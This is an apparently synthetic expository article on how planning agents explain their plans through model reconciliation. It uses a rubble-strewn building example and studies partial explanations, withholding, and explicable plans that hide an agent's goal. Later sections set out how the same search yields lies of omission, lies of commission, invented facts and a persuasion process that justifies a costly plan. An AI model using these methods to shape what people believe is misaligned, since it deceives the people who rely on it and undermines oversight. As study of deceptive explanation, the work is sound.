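# False and partial explanations by planning agents

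## How a planning agent explains its plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out in advance a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A planning agent is a robot or program that does this. People who work alongside one will sometimes ask why it chose a plan they would never have picked themselves. In one line of research, the agent answers with a few facts chosen to make the plan look like the best one available. Whether the person accepts the plan then depends on what those facts lead them to believe. The agent can therefore also win acceptance with false statements, or with true ones that leave the person mistaken about other things that matter.

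This work began at Arizona State University in 2017, when Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues published *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They criticized earlier planners for explaining decisions purely in terms of the planner's own knowledge, which they called a soliloquy. A soliloquy may be enough for the engineer who built the system, but it is of little use to someone who holds different beliefs about the task, because it may not address the belief that made the plan look odd.

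### Plans and the models behind them

An agent computes its plan from a planning model, which consists of the facts that can be true or false, the actions, the starting state and the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, effects on the facts, and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's conditions hold when the agent reaches that action and the goal holds at the end. The cost of a valid plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and the cost of an invalid plan is infinite. A plan is optimal when no valid plan costs less.

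The cost of a plan depends on the model, so we write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M. The lowest cost of any valid plan in M is C_min(M), and π is optimal in M exactly when C(π, M) = C_min(M).

The early papers repeatedly use the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. Someone who doesn't know about the risk of toppling expects a plan without the tuck, so the tuck looks like wasted effort and the robot's optimal plan looks like a mistake.

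Explaining a plan involves two models. The agent's model, M^R, is the one the agent plans with and believes to be true. The human's mental model, M_h^R, is what the person believes about the agent's task and abilities. The two can differ in any component, including the goal. The agent does not see M_h^R directly, so it uses an estimate written in the same formal language as its own model. As Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) concede in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning problems).

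A small constructed example makes the difference concrete. It adapts, for this text, the building map in Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), where a person outside a damaged building asks a robot inside it for a photograph of the swimming pool and gets back a strangely roundabout route. The routes and costs here are invented:

- Route A costs 4 and route B costs 5. Both go through a door.
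- Route C costs 9 and goes the long way round.
- Route D costs 6 and exists only because a wall has collapsed.
- Each heap of rubble adds 10 to any route it lies on. Heap x lies on A, heap y on B, and heap z on the last stretch, which B and D share.

The robot knows all of this. In its model, M^R, route A has a cost of 14, B has a cost of 25 (two heaps of rubble), D has a cost of 16, and C has the lowest cost, 9. The person is working from the old blueprint, so they don't know about the rubble and think the wall still stands. In their model, M_h^R, A has a cost of 4, B has a cost of 5, and D does not exist. When the robot sets off along C, the person sees it take a route with more than twice the cost of A. If it had taken D instead, the person would have thought the plan was impossible, because in their model a wall blocks the way.

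### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti and his co-authors treat a request for an explanation as a sign that the person's model differs from the agent's, and the explanation as a correction to the person's model. Model reconciliation takes the agent's model M^R, the person's model M_h^R, and a plan π that is optimal in M^R. It returns a model update, which is a set of facts for the person to add to or remove from their model so that π is optimal there too. The size of an update is the number of facts in it.

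The person usually expected some other plan, which the literature calls the foil. "Why not route A?" names a foil, while the general question "Why route C?" names none and so, in effect, covers every alternative. An answer to the general question therefore has to make the plan optimal, not just better than one rival. In the example, heap x alone answers the question about route A, since A then costs 14 against 9 for C. But the person may then ask about route B, which still costs 5. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes explanation with named foils as a process that may take several such rounds.

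For the general question the agent searches through possible updates in order of size. The procedure in Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 paper comes down to this:

1. Begin with the empty update, which leaves the mental model as it is.
2. Take the smallest update not yet examined, apply it to the mental model, and compute the cheapest plan in the result.
3. If π costs no more than that plan, stop and return the update.
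4. Otherwise extend the update by one fact, in every permitted way, add the extended versions to the queue, and go back to step 2.

The search tries small updates before large ones, so no update smaller than the first to pass the test in step 3 could pass it. That first update is the minimally complete explanation (MCE), the smallest true update after which the person can find no better plan. For the Fetch, the MCE is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm.

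Step 4 keeps the explanation true by restricting which updates are permitted. The agent may add a fact only if M^R contains it, and may remove a fact only if M^R lacks it, so every update must move the mental model towards M^R. No other step requires the explanation to be true. The test in step 3 compares costs inside the person's updated model, and invented updates could pass it just as well as true ones. Chakraborti and colleagues noted at the end of their 2017 paper that a planner without this constraint could produce explanations it knows to be untrue.

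The constraint also guarantees that the search succeeds. If the agent keeps correcting the mental model one fact at a time, it eventually reaches M^R, where π is optimal by assumption. Telling the person every difference between the two models therefore always works, but it makes for a long explanation, and the search is meant to stop earlier.

The running example has four differences: x, y, z and the collapsed wall. The table gives the cost of each route in the person's model after various updates.

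| What the robot tells the person | A | B | C | D | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5 | 9 | no route | A |
| x | 14 | 5 | 9 | no route | B |
| y | 4 | 15 | 9 | no route | A |
| z | 4 | 15 | 9 | no route | A |
| The wall has collapsed | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | A |
| x and y | 14 | 15 | 9 | no route | C |
| All four facts | 14 | 25 | 9 | 16 | C |

None of the four true facts justifies route C on its own. Three of them leave the cost of A unchanged, and x only shifts the person's preference from A to B. The update {x, y} raises the cost of both routes through the door, which makes C the lowest-cost route. This update is an MCE, so the robot only needs to say, "There is rubble here and here."

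The pair {x, z} would pass the test too, since z also lies on B. The definition of an MCE gives no reason to prefer either pair, so the robot may return whichever it finds first. But the choice affects what the person can learn later without coming to doubt the plan. A stricter kind of explanation, the minimally monotonic explanation (MME), addresses this.

The example also shows a shortcut in the search. Before any explanation, the person thinks A is better than C. An update can change that only if it concerns one of those two routes, and x is the only fact that does, so every successful explanation must include x. Once the person knows x, the rival is B, and only y and z concern B. Sreedharan and colleagues build this reasoning into the algorithm, which looks first at changes that concern the plan being explained or the plan that currently beats it.

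Even so, the search slows down as the number of differences between the models grows. Four differences allow 16 possible updates and ten allow 1,024, and the search has to solve a planning problem optimally for each update it examines. In the 2017 tests, Chakraborti and colleagues made artificial mental models by deleting conditions and effects at random from three standard planning domains. On four block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences. With ten, it took 48 seconds on the easiest problem and nearly two hours on the hardest, though the explanations included only two or three of the ten differences. In a logistics domain with five differences, the explanations included four or five.

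The group also tried a version that takes less computation, replacing the optimality test with a few rough checks, such as whether every action in the plan contributes to a later action or to the goal. On two of the logistics problems, this version returned three facts, while the exact search had needed five. The three facts were true, but five is the minimum, so a person who heard only three could still have found a better plan.

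### What the method assumes about the person

The basic version assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot. Someone who had overlooked route B would be satisfied with x alone, so the robot would tell them more than they needed. Someone who could not compare the routes at all might not be convinced even by {x, y}. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest loosening the test so that the plan need only be within some margin of the best one.

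A harder assumption to meet is that the agent knows M_h^R. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes the person has already heard about heap x. It will mention only y, and route A will look as good to the person as before. One remedy is to keep several candidate mental models and search for a single update that works in all of them, which the 2021 paper calls a conformant explanation. Here the robot would mention both x and y, at the risk of repeating something the person already knows. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption of a known mental model unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because people won't spell out everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to predict the relevant difference from the person's question.

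*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In hybrid systems, which mix discrete choices with continuous quantities, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so there is no general way to run the test in step 3.

In one study in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, participants had to justify a given plan to a teammate. They saw their own map and the map their teammate would see. When the experimenters asked them to keep the information to a minimum, most gave MCEs, which is decent evidence that MCEs are natural for people to give. But the participants were shown their teammate's beliefs, which a robot or a human colleague would have to guess.

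### False statements, lies, withholding and honest errors

A "true" update here is one that agrees with M^R, and M^R can be wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati note in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that the agent can explain only with respect to what it believes, and that it may have to correct those beliefs while talking to the person. Suppose the robot's camera has mistaken a shadow for heap x. The robot makes an honest error when it says there is rubble on route A. The statement passes the constraint, but it is false, and the plan it supports is a bad one because A really costs 4.

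The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it to be true. Philosophers wrote this definition for human speakers, but it applies fairly well to a planner. The planner believes a fact if M^R contains it, and it intends a statement to be believed if it picks that statement for the effect that believing it will have on the mental model. According to *Lying and Deception*, some philosophers now deny that a lie requires an intention to deceive. That dispute matters little here, because a search that selects statements by their effect on the person's beliefs already includes that intention.

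On the traditional definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is false. A robot that believes the door is clear but reports rubble in front of it is lying, even if rubble has fallen there without its knowledge. *Truthful AI* (2021) instead defines a lie as a false statement that the system selected strategically for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it truthful. This definition is useful for systems whose beliefs are hard to establish, though a planner's beliefs are easy to establish because they are written down in M^R. The paper also distinguishes an honest system, which avoids asserting what it does not believe, from a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. The constraint in step 4 makes the planner honest, but makes it truthful only as far as M^R is accurate.

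The robot also withholds information. After hearing {x, y}, the person still believes that the wall is standing, and the robot knows it isn't but doesn't say so. Withholding means leaving a false belief uncorrected without saying anything false. By the traditional definition it cannot be a lie, because a lie requires a statement, but it may still be deception. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Ellin counts deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the other person into a false conclusion. He also counts true but misleading statements as deception.

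*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a paper on the logic of lying, argues that silence can be a lie, because a person can lie by failing to act when everyone knows the rules. In its example, children with muddy faces must step forward once they know they are muddy, so a child who knows and stays put has told the others something false. The argument seems right, but it requires an agreed rule. If the robot and its supervisor had agreed that the robot would report every change to the building, its silence about the wall would amount to a claim that the wall stands. Model reconciliation includes no such agreement, since the robot commits only to justifying its plan.

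In everyday speech, a lie of omission means keeping back something one ought to have mentioned. Chakraborti and Kambhampati use the phrase for a false statement that denies something in the agent's own model. Their robot commits a lie of omission when it says there is no door between the engine room and the pool, although it knows the door is there. A lie of commission, in their usage, adds something that M^R does not contain, such as rubble blocking that same door. Both are lies in the ordinary sense. The robot's silence about the collapsed wall is neither kind of lie in their usage, though many people would call it a lie of omission. The same paper also uses "omissions" for the facts a minimal explanation leaves out, so within a few paragraphs the word covers both a flat denial and a silence.

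## True explanations and plans that leave false beliefs in place

The explanation {x, y} is true and justifies route C, but it leaves the person thinking that the wall is standing. Suppose they later notice that it has collapsed. Their map now shows route D with a cost of 6, against 9 for C, because nobody has told them about heap z on D's last stretch. Learning a true fact has therefore made the robot's plan look like a mistake again.

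In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's version of the story, the person then asks why the robot didn't come in through the gap in the wall, and the robot has to apologize and explain that it couldn't get through there either. In the running example, that second explanation would be heap z, which raises D to 16 and makes C the best route again.

### Explanations that a later fact can undo

The person's view of the plan can therefore go from good to bad and back to good while they learn nothing but true facts. The literature calls this non-monotonicity. It affects {x, y} but not {x, z}, the other explanation of the same length:

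| What the person knows | A | B | C | D | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 14 | 15 | 9 | no route | C |
| x, y and the collapsed wall | 14 | 15 | 9 | 6 | D |
| x and z | 14 | 15 | 9 | no route | C |
| x, z and the collapsed wall | 14 | 15 | 9 | 16 | C |
| x, y and z | 14 | 25 | 9 | no route | C |
| All four facts | 14 | 25 | 9 | 16 | C |

An update E is monotonic if the plan π stays optimal no matter what other true facts the person learns. Formally, C(π, M_h^R + E′) = C_min(M_h^R + E′) for every true update E′ that contains E. The minimally monotonic explanation (MME) is the smallest update with this property, which here is {x, z}.

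To find an MME, Sreedharan and colleagues search in the opposite direction from an MCE search. They start from M^R, as if the person knew everything, and look for the largest set of facts that the agent can safely leave out. Route A looks best if the robot leaves out x, and route D looks best if it leaves out z. Any explanation that lacks either fact is therefore unsafe, which rules out {x, y} without further calculation. C remains the best route if the robot leaves out y, the wall or both, so the MME is {x, z}.

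This extra protection often doesn't make the explanation longer. In eight of the twelve test problems that Sreedharan and colleagues report, the MME was the same size as the MCE. In the other four, all block-stacking problems, it needed one to three more facts. Finding an MME usually took much longer, though. On the rover problems, it took between half an hour and a little over an hour, compared with less than two minutes for an MCE.

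A monotonic explanation keeps later facts from making the plan look wrong, but it can still leave the person with a false belief that leads them to make mistakes. In the Fetch robot example, the MCE is the fact that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks incomplete, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too. The MME prevents this by telling them that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso, but it doesn't mention that the arm has to be tucked. Someone who has heard only the MME could reasonably conclude that lowering the torso is enough. If they later drive the robot with its arm stretched out, it may topple over. Someone who had heard the MCE would have tucked the arm, which also lowers the torso, and the robot would have moved safely.

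Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that people will base later decisions on a mental model that is only partly true. Suppose the person outside the building has a crew that can reach some of the rubble, but not heap x. After the explanation {x, y}, they might send the crew to clear heap y, expecting this to open route B at a cost of 5. But z still lies on B, so the route would cost 15. After {x, z}, they might have the crew clear z instead, and B would still cost 15 because of y. Clearing z would also open route D at a cost of 6, but the person doesn't know that D exists. The MME guarantees only that no further fact about the present situation will discredit route C, not that the person knows enough to make the next decision.

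### Choosing which facts to leave out

An agent that has several equally short explanations has to choose between them. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the designer can weight each fact so that the search prefers some facts to others, with no other change to the algorithm. They also cite an earlier study in which people did not always interpret logically equivalent explanations in the same way, and tended to prefer facts about the effects of actions. An agent could use such preferences to make its explanations clearer, or just to make people more likely to accept them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether an agent may give people the explanation they prefer when a more valid one is available, but leave the question open.

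In the running example, the more robust explanation, {x, z}, is also less likely to lead to further corrections. An agent that wanted to avoid further questions would choose it, because the person could then see the collapsed wall without finding anything odd about the plan. With {x, y}, the person would come back to ask about D and would end up knowing all four facts.

The robot can also say less by first finding out what the person believes. It asks about the points it is unsure of, then explains only what the answers make necessary. Sreedharan and colleagues call this dialogue a contingent explanation, in contrast to a single conformant explanation that covers every case. In their rescue example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. She does, so the plan already looks optimal to her and the robot has nothing to explain.

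But the robot can save words in the same way when the person is wrong. Suppose route B is open, but the robot suspects that the person has it marked as closed for repairs and asks whether they do. If they say no, the robot has to mention both x and y. If they say yes, x alone is enough, because the person won't consider B. The robot has then heard the person state a false belief and used it to shorten its explanation. If the person later finds out that B is open, they will think it costs 5 and wonder why the robot didn't take it.

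Sreedharan and colleagues admit that such questions exploit the person's lack of knowledge and that one could see this as "lying by omission", although the robot only withholds information and states nothing false. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say the practice seems worrisome but is legitimate by the usual standards for explanations. The gain is also fairly small. Asking first shortened the explanation in 17 of the 30 problems on which Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method, usually by a single fact. The whole exchange, including the questions, was longer than the conformant explanation in 19.

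### Is a partial explanation deceptive?

The best defense of partial explanations is that people give them all the time. In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues take three properties of good explanations from the social sciences. A good explanation is contrastive (it compares what happened with an alternative), social (it takes account of what the listener believes) and selective (it includes only the relevant details). A person who asks about a route doesn't want a survey of the building, and someone directing a rescue may have no time for one. The group's 2021 paper compares the method to doctors telling patients less than they tell colleagues, and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's.

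Those comparisons are imperfect. A physics student who continues with the subject will be taught the rest, but the robot has no plan to mention the wall. The same paper notes that doctors often have to keep their explanations consistent throughout a treatment, which is a reason to prefer an MME to an MCE.

The evidence that people select facts in this way is also mixed. In the study where people justified plans to a teammate, the participants whom Sreedharan and colleagues had asked to be brief mostly gave MCEs. Twelve others, who had no such instruction, mostly passed on every difference between the two maps. The researchers had predicted that participants would leave out irrelevant details, and they judged that this prediction had failed. The maps didn't differ very much and nobody was short of time, which may account for the result. Still, it suggests that the designer imposes minimal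 explanations, and that people don't always give them unprompted.

Another defense is that the robot leaves out the wall to keep its explanation short, not to hide the wall from the person. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that someone would have to program the other deceptive behaviors in their paper deliberately, whereas these omissions follow from the search for the shortest explanation. That makes it harder to accuse anyone of deceiving the person, but it also means that nobody has decided whether the uncorrected beliefs are harmless.

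A more useful test is whether the person's acceptance of the plan depends on a false belief. After {x, y} it does, because C looks best only if the person thinks the wall is standing. After {x, z} it doesn't, because they would accept C either way. An agent that knows this and gives {x, y} is relying on a belief it knows to be false. That is close to deception, even though the person correctly concludes that C is the best route. The contingent explanation is harder to defend, because if the robot asks someone whether route B is closed and doesn't correct them when they say yes, they will naturally assume they were right.

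### Plans that avoid the question

The robot can avoid explaining anything by doing what the person expects. An explicable plan is one that the agent chooses for this reason. It must be valid in M^R but need not be optimal there, and its cost in the person's model, C(π, M_h^R), must be close to C_min(M_h^R). In the running example, the robot would take route A and climb over heap x, at an actual cost of 14 instead of 9 for route C. The person sees the robot take the lowest-cost route on their map, which they think costs 4, so they have no reason to ask about it and learn none of the four facts.

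An agent can have good reasons to leave false beliefs in place. A rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building may have very little bandwidth for explanations. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) also describes a robot that can perform complex new maneuvers after a software update. It could reveal a few of them and otherwise behave as before, so that the user learns about the changes gradually and isn't startled by all of them at once.

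An explicable plan can also hide the agent's goal. In one scene in Chakraborti and Kambhampati's paper, the robot wants to relax by the pool, but the person thinks its goal is to photograph the pool. The robot takes the route the person expects, although the rubble hurts its feet a little. The best route is the same for both goals, so the person has no reason to suspect anything. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that the definition of an explicable plan allows this, because it requires the agent to do what the person expects but not for the reasons they expect. A minimal explanation might not reveal the goal either. The goal is one more fact in the planning model, and the search for an explanation can leave it out if the plan is optimal for both the false goal and the true one.

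People don't always accept an explicable plan without asking for an explanation. In a study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 27 participants played the commander outside the building and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. They asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the difficulty of checking a plan by eye. According to the group's 2021 report of the study, Sreedharan and colleagues answered these requests with an empty explanation, so participants learned nothing from it about the differences between their map and the robot's.

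### Trading explanation length against plan cost

An agent doesn't have to choose between explaining everything necessary and explaining nothing. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* treats the choice of plan and the choice of explanation as a single problem. The agent looks for a plan π and a true update E such that π is valid in M^R and optimal in M_h^R + E. Among all such pairs, it picks the one that minimizes

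|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C_min(M^R))

The first term is the length of the explanation. The second is the extra cost of the plan, compared with the best plan the agent knows of, multiplied by a weight α that the designer sets. In the running example, the best the robot can do with each route is this:

| Route | Facts the robot must tell | True cost above that of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 5 | 5α |
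| B | x | 16 | 1 + 16α |
| C | x and y, or x and z | 0 | 2 |
| D | x, y and the collapsed wall | 7 | 3 + 7α |

The robot never chooses route B or D. If α is below 0.4, it takes A and says nothing. If α is above 0.4, it takes C and mentions two facts. At α = 0 only the length of the explanation counts, so the robot accepts any extra cost to shorten it. At the other extreme, Chakraborti and colleagues show that setting α to the total number of differences between the models is always enough to make the agent choose its own best plan.

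Even at α = 0, the robot may have to explain something, because the plan the person expects may be impossible. In the paper's rescue scenario, the commander expects the robot to take a path that is no longer passable. With a low α, the robot clears some rubble to follow a similar path and explains one change to the map. With a higher α, it takes a more efficient route through an opening the commander doesn't know about and explains three changes.

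In the study with 27 participants, plans that needed less explanation had higher costs. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 facts to explain. The compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. The explicable plans needed none, but their cost was 16, nearly three times that of the optimal plans.

Both terms in the objective measure costs to the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the objective ignores the effort a person puts into understanding a plan or an explanation. It also ignores the harm that a false belief may do later. If α is 0.3, route A's total of 1.5 is lower than C's total of 2, although A leaves the person ignorant of four facts and C of only two. If the designer added a penalty of 0.5 for each fact the person still doesn't know, the totals would be 3.5 for A and 3 for C, so the robot would choose C and explain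 itself.

### Behavior as evidence

So far, the person's model has changed only when the robot told them something. But people also learn from what they see a robot do. If they watch it take route A, they have some evidence that A is clear. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe this with probabilities. The person considers several models that the agent might have and gives each a prior probability P(M). After observing behavior τ, they update these by Bayes' rule:

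P(M | τ) ∝ P(τ | M) × P(M)

Here P(τ | M) is the probability of behavior τ if M is the agent's model. A common choice makes efficient plans more likely than inefficient ones. The set also contains a model M^0, which represents the possibility that the agent's model is one the person hasn't considered. M^0 gives every behavior the same small probability, so its own probability rises when the agent does something that is unlikely under every other model. An explicable plan is one that keeps the probability of M^0 low.

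People do seem to reason this way. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which participants saw the start of a robot's path through an office and guessed its goal. The researchers told them that the goal might be coffee, mail or something else. When the path to the coffee was direct, 28 of 31 participants guessed correctly. When it was roundabout, 27 of 30 thought that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. Because the researchers had mentioned the possibility of other goals, the result probably overstates how readily people would think of it on their own. But it does suggest that odd behavior makes people doubt their assumptions, while expected behavior leaves them confident.

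In the 2021 paper, deceptive behavior is behavior meant to convince the person of something false about the agent's model or its future plans. The measure is

deception(τ) ∝ −P(M^R | τ)

The score is higher when the person, after watching the agent, considers the true model less probable. It reaches its maximum of zero when they have ruled out the true model.

Suppose the person gives a probability of 70% to the old blueprint, 20% to the true model of the building and 10% to M^0. Under the blueprint and the true model, they expect the robot to take the optimal route of the four, while under M^0 each route is equally likely. The robot then takes a route without saying anything. If it takes A, the person becomes almost certain of something false, because the probability of the blueprint rises to 97% and that of the true model falls to zero. If it takes C, the probability of the blueprint falls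 to zero and that of the true model rises to 89%.

The measure works less well when the person hasn't thought of the true model at all, which is the situation explicable plans are mainly intended for. The true model's probability is then zero whatever the agent does. An explicable plan therefore gets the maximum score, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, but so does every other plan. Suppose the person considers only the blueprint, at 90%, and M^0, at 10%. Taking A raises the blueprint to 97%, while taking C leaves only M^0, so the person realizes they were wrong and can ask what is going on. The formula gives both actions the same score. A more informative measure would be how much the behavior strengthens the person's belief in a false model.

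Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that explicable plans could count as white lies, since they are meant to make the interaction easier and involve no malice. The 2020 version of the argument assumes that the agent can't explain itself in words. For such an agent, doing what people expect may well be the kindest option. The justification is much weaker for a robot that only has to say, "There is rubble here and here."

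They also describe a restricted version, in which the agent picks, from the plans that are optimal in M^R, the one that best fits what the person expects. They call this lying by omission, though again the agent states nothing false. In the running example, the robot would have no choice, because C is the only optimal route. But suppose heap x were smaller and added only 5 to the cost of A. Then A and C would both really cost 9, and the robot would take A because the person expects it. With the same starting probabilities, and with A and C equally likely under the true model, taking A would lower the probability of the true model from 20% to 12%, while taking C would raise it to 80%. A robot that tossed a coin between the two routes would also take A half the time, so even someone who knew M^R couldn't tell from the route alone whether the robot had chosen it for its effect on the person.

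## False explanations made by the same search

In the cases so far, the robot has left the person with false beliefs without saying anything false. All that keeps it from lying is the truth constraint, which permits an update only if it moves the mental model towards M^R. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues noted in a few sentences at the end of their paper that a planner without this constraint could deceive people. They called the results "alternative explanations", acknowledged ethical concerns, and described white lies as a neglected subject for research.

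Two members of the group soon took up the idea of false explanations. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) describe a searcher in a damaged building whose teammate asks about a roundabout route. An honest searcher would have to report several heaps of rubble, while the false claim that rubble blocks one particular door would explain the route in a single sentence. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, the written version of his 2018 talk as president of the main American AI society, Kambhampati (2019) imagines a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to make them eat healthily. He describes this as bringing M_h^R closer to a model other than M^R.

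Chakraborti and Kambhampati give the detailed account in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, where they define two kinds of lie and a more general process of persuasion. Sreedharan and colleagues cover the same methods, with a few additions, in a short section of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati say that relaxing the truth constraint can "hijack" model reconciliation.

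The test at the heart of the search is the same in every version: the plan must cost no more than any other plan in the person's updated model. The versions differ in which model the search aims at and in what they require of the plan:

| Process | Model the search aims at | Must the plan be optimal in M^R? |
|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | M^R | yes |
| Lie of omission | an empty model | yes |
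| Lie of commission | none | yes |
| Persuasion process | none | no |

### Lies of omission

For a lie of omission, Chakraborti and Kambhampati have the agent search toward an empty model instead of M^R. An empty model contains no facts to add, so the agent can only remove facts from the person's model. If it removes a fact that M^R contains, it denies something it believes.

In the running example, the robot says, "There is no door." If the person believes this, routes A and B disappear, leaving only C. The lie takes one update instead of the two needed for the truth. In the paper's version, the robot also says that the map seems to be wrong, which is true, but not about the door.

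This kind of lie isn't always possible. To work out when it is, Chakraborti and Kambhampati start from a person who knows nothing. In the running example, the shortest explanation for this person (the MCE) is that route C exists, since they don't know of any other route. But if they later learn about the door, A and B will look better than C. To prevent that, the robot would have to give a longer explanation (the MME) that also tells them about heaps x and z. According to the paper, a lie of omission can arise when the person's actual beliefs fall somewhere between the two.

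The person in the example is in roughly that position. They know about route C and the door, but not about the heaps that make C the better choice. By denying the door, the robot returns them to the stage where C looked best because they knew too little to question it. The robot would have no reason to lie to someone who already knew about x and z, because they would accept C without an explanation. If a person didn't know that route C existed, denying other facts would not make them accept it.

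The exact condition, which follows from the definition, is that removing facts from the person's model must be enough on its own to make the plan optimal. The Fetch robot doesn't meet this condition. The person thinks tucking the arm is a wasted step because, in their model, no action requires a tucked arm. Removing facts can rule out a rival plan, but it can't create such a requirement. Any plan that works with the tuck therefore also works without it, and has a lower cost if tucking has any cost. To justify the tuck, the robot has to add a condition, either the real one or an invented one.

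Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that whether a lie is one of omission can also depend on how the designer wrote the model. Suppose the robot falsely says that a doorway is full of rubble. This adds a fact if the model lists heaps of rubble, but removes one if the model lists clear doorways. The distinction therefore describes how the search finds a lie and has little bearing on how serious the lie is.

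Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an explanation reconstructed afterwards could also count as a lie, because it describes a model the agent never used when choosing the plan. They set this case aside, along with minimal explanations, and reserve the word "lies" for information the agent knows to be false.

### Lies of commission

The search for a lie of commission has no target, so the agent may change the mental model in any direction. It stops at the first version in which the plan is optimal. In the running example, the agent could again replace two true statements with one false one, that the doorway is full of rubble. This adds 10 to the costs of both A and B in the person's model, raising them to 14 and 15, so C looks best at 9.

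The building does contain rubble and a doorway, so this lie only combines familiar things in a false way. Sreedharan and colleagues note that there are finitely many such lies as long as the agent introduces no new kinds of fact or action. Introducing new kinds takes what Chakraborti and Kambhampati call imagination. Their example is the Wumpus, a monster that lurks in a cave in a well-known AI textbook exercise. The building is laid out as a grid, like the cave, which prompts the robot to tell the person to flee because there is a Wumpus near the door. The person, who works on planning, believes it. Neither model contained monsters, so the robot has to invent the creature before it can place one on the map.

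The Wumpus is a joke, but Chakraborti and Kambhampati also suggest practical ways to invent things. One comes from story generation. Porteous and colleagues had built a system that adds new actions to a planning model by looking up words with similar or opposite meanings in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. From an action for opening a door, such a system might derive one for locking it, and the robot could then claim that someone had locked the door. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also suggest using a theory of how models change over time, which other researchers had developed to track a user's drifting model. After an earthquake, for instance, the robot might use the theory to claim that a wall had fallen, which the person would easily believe. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest large language models as another possible source. These are all proposals, and neither the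 paper nor the book describes a working system.

The search assumes that whatever the robot says goes straight into the person's mental model, so a lie about a Wumpus works as well as one about a heap of rubble. A person would believe in the rubble more readily, and might ask for evidence of the Wumpus. A designer could allow for this by weighting each fact, as with true explanations, so that the search favors plausible lies.

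### When the person learns more

Both lies fail once the person discovers that the wall has collapsed:

| What the person believes | A | B | C | D | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no door | no route | no route | 9 | no route | C |
| The doorway is full of rubble | 14 | 15 | 9 | no route | C |
| There is no door, and the wall has collapsed | no route | no route | 9 | 6 | D |
| The doorway is full of rubble, and the wall has collapsed | 14 | 15 | 9 | 6 | D |
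| There is no door, the wall has collapsed, and heap z is there | no route | no route | 9 | 16 | C |

Neither lie affects route D, so D looks best as soon as the person knows it exists. The true explanation {x, y} fails in the same way. If the robot told one of the lies, it now has to mention heap z to defend its plan. It has then made two statements, one false and one true. The MME, {x, z}, also takes two statements, and it would still have held after the person learned about D.

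No single statement about the door, the doorway, the wall or the three heaps makes C look best both before and after the person learns about the wall. So in this example, a lie is shorter than the truth only if the person learns nothing more about the building.

Unlike {x, y}, the lies stop working if the person learns that the door exists and the doorway is clear, because route A then appears to cost 4 again. The robot then has to report the heaps it could have mentioned at the start, or tell another lie. The person might discover the truth just by acting on a lie, since a crew sent to clear the doorway would find nothing to clear. An explanation that depends on a lie can never be monotonic, because one of the facts the person may learn is that the lie is false.

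### The persuasion process

So far, the robot has lied to justify a good plan. Route C is the best route, and the person would agree if they knew everything. But Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that the procedure doesn't need a good plan. The persuasion process takes only the mental model M_h^R and a plan π as inputs, not M^R, and outputs any model in which π is optimal. If the person has asked about particular foils, the agent only has to make π look better than those.

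In the running example, the robot could use this process to justify any of the four routes:

| Route | Actual cost | Shortest true update that makes it look best | Shortest update of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | none needed | none needed |
| B | 25 | x | x |
| C | 9 | x and y, or x and z | no door, or rubble in the doorway |
| D | 16 | x, y and the collapsed wall | the collapsed wall, plus either lie about the door |

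Route B is the most revealing case because the robot can justify the worst of the four routes without lying, just by mentioning heap x. The person then accepts a route that costs nearly three times as much as Route C.

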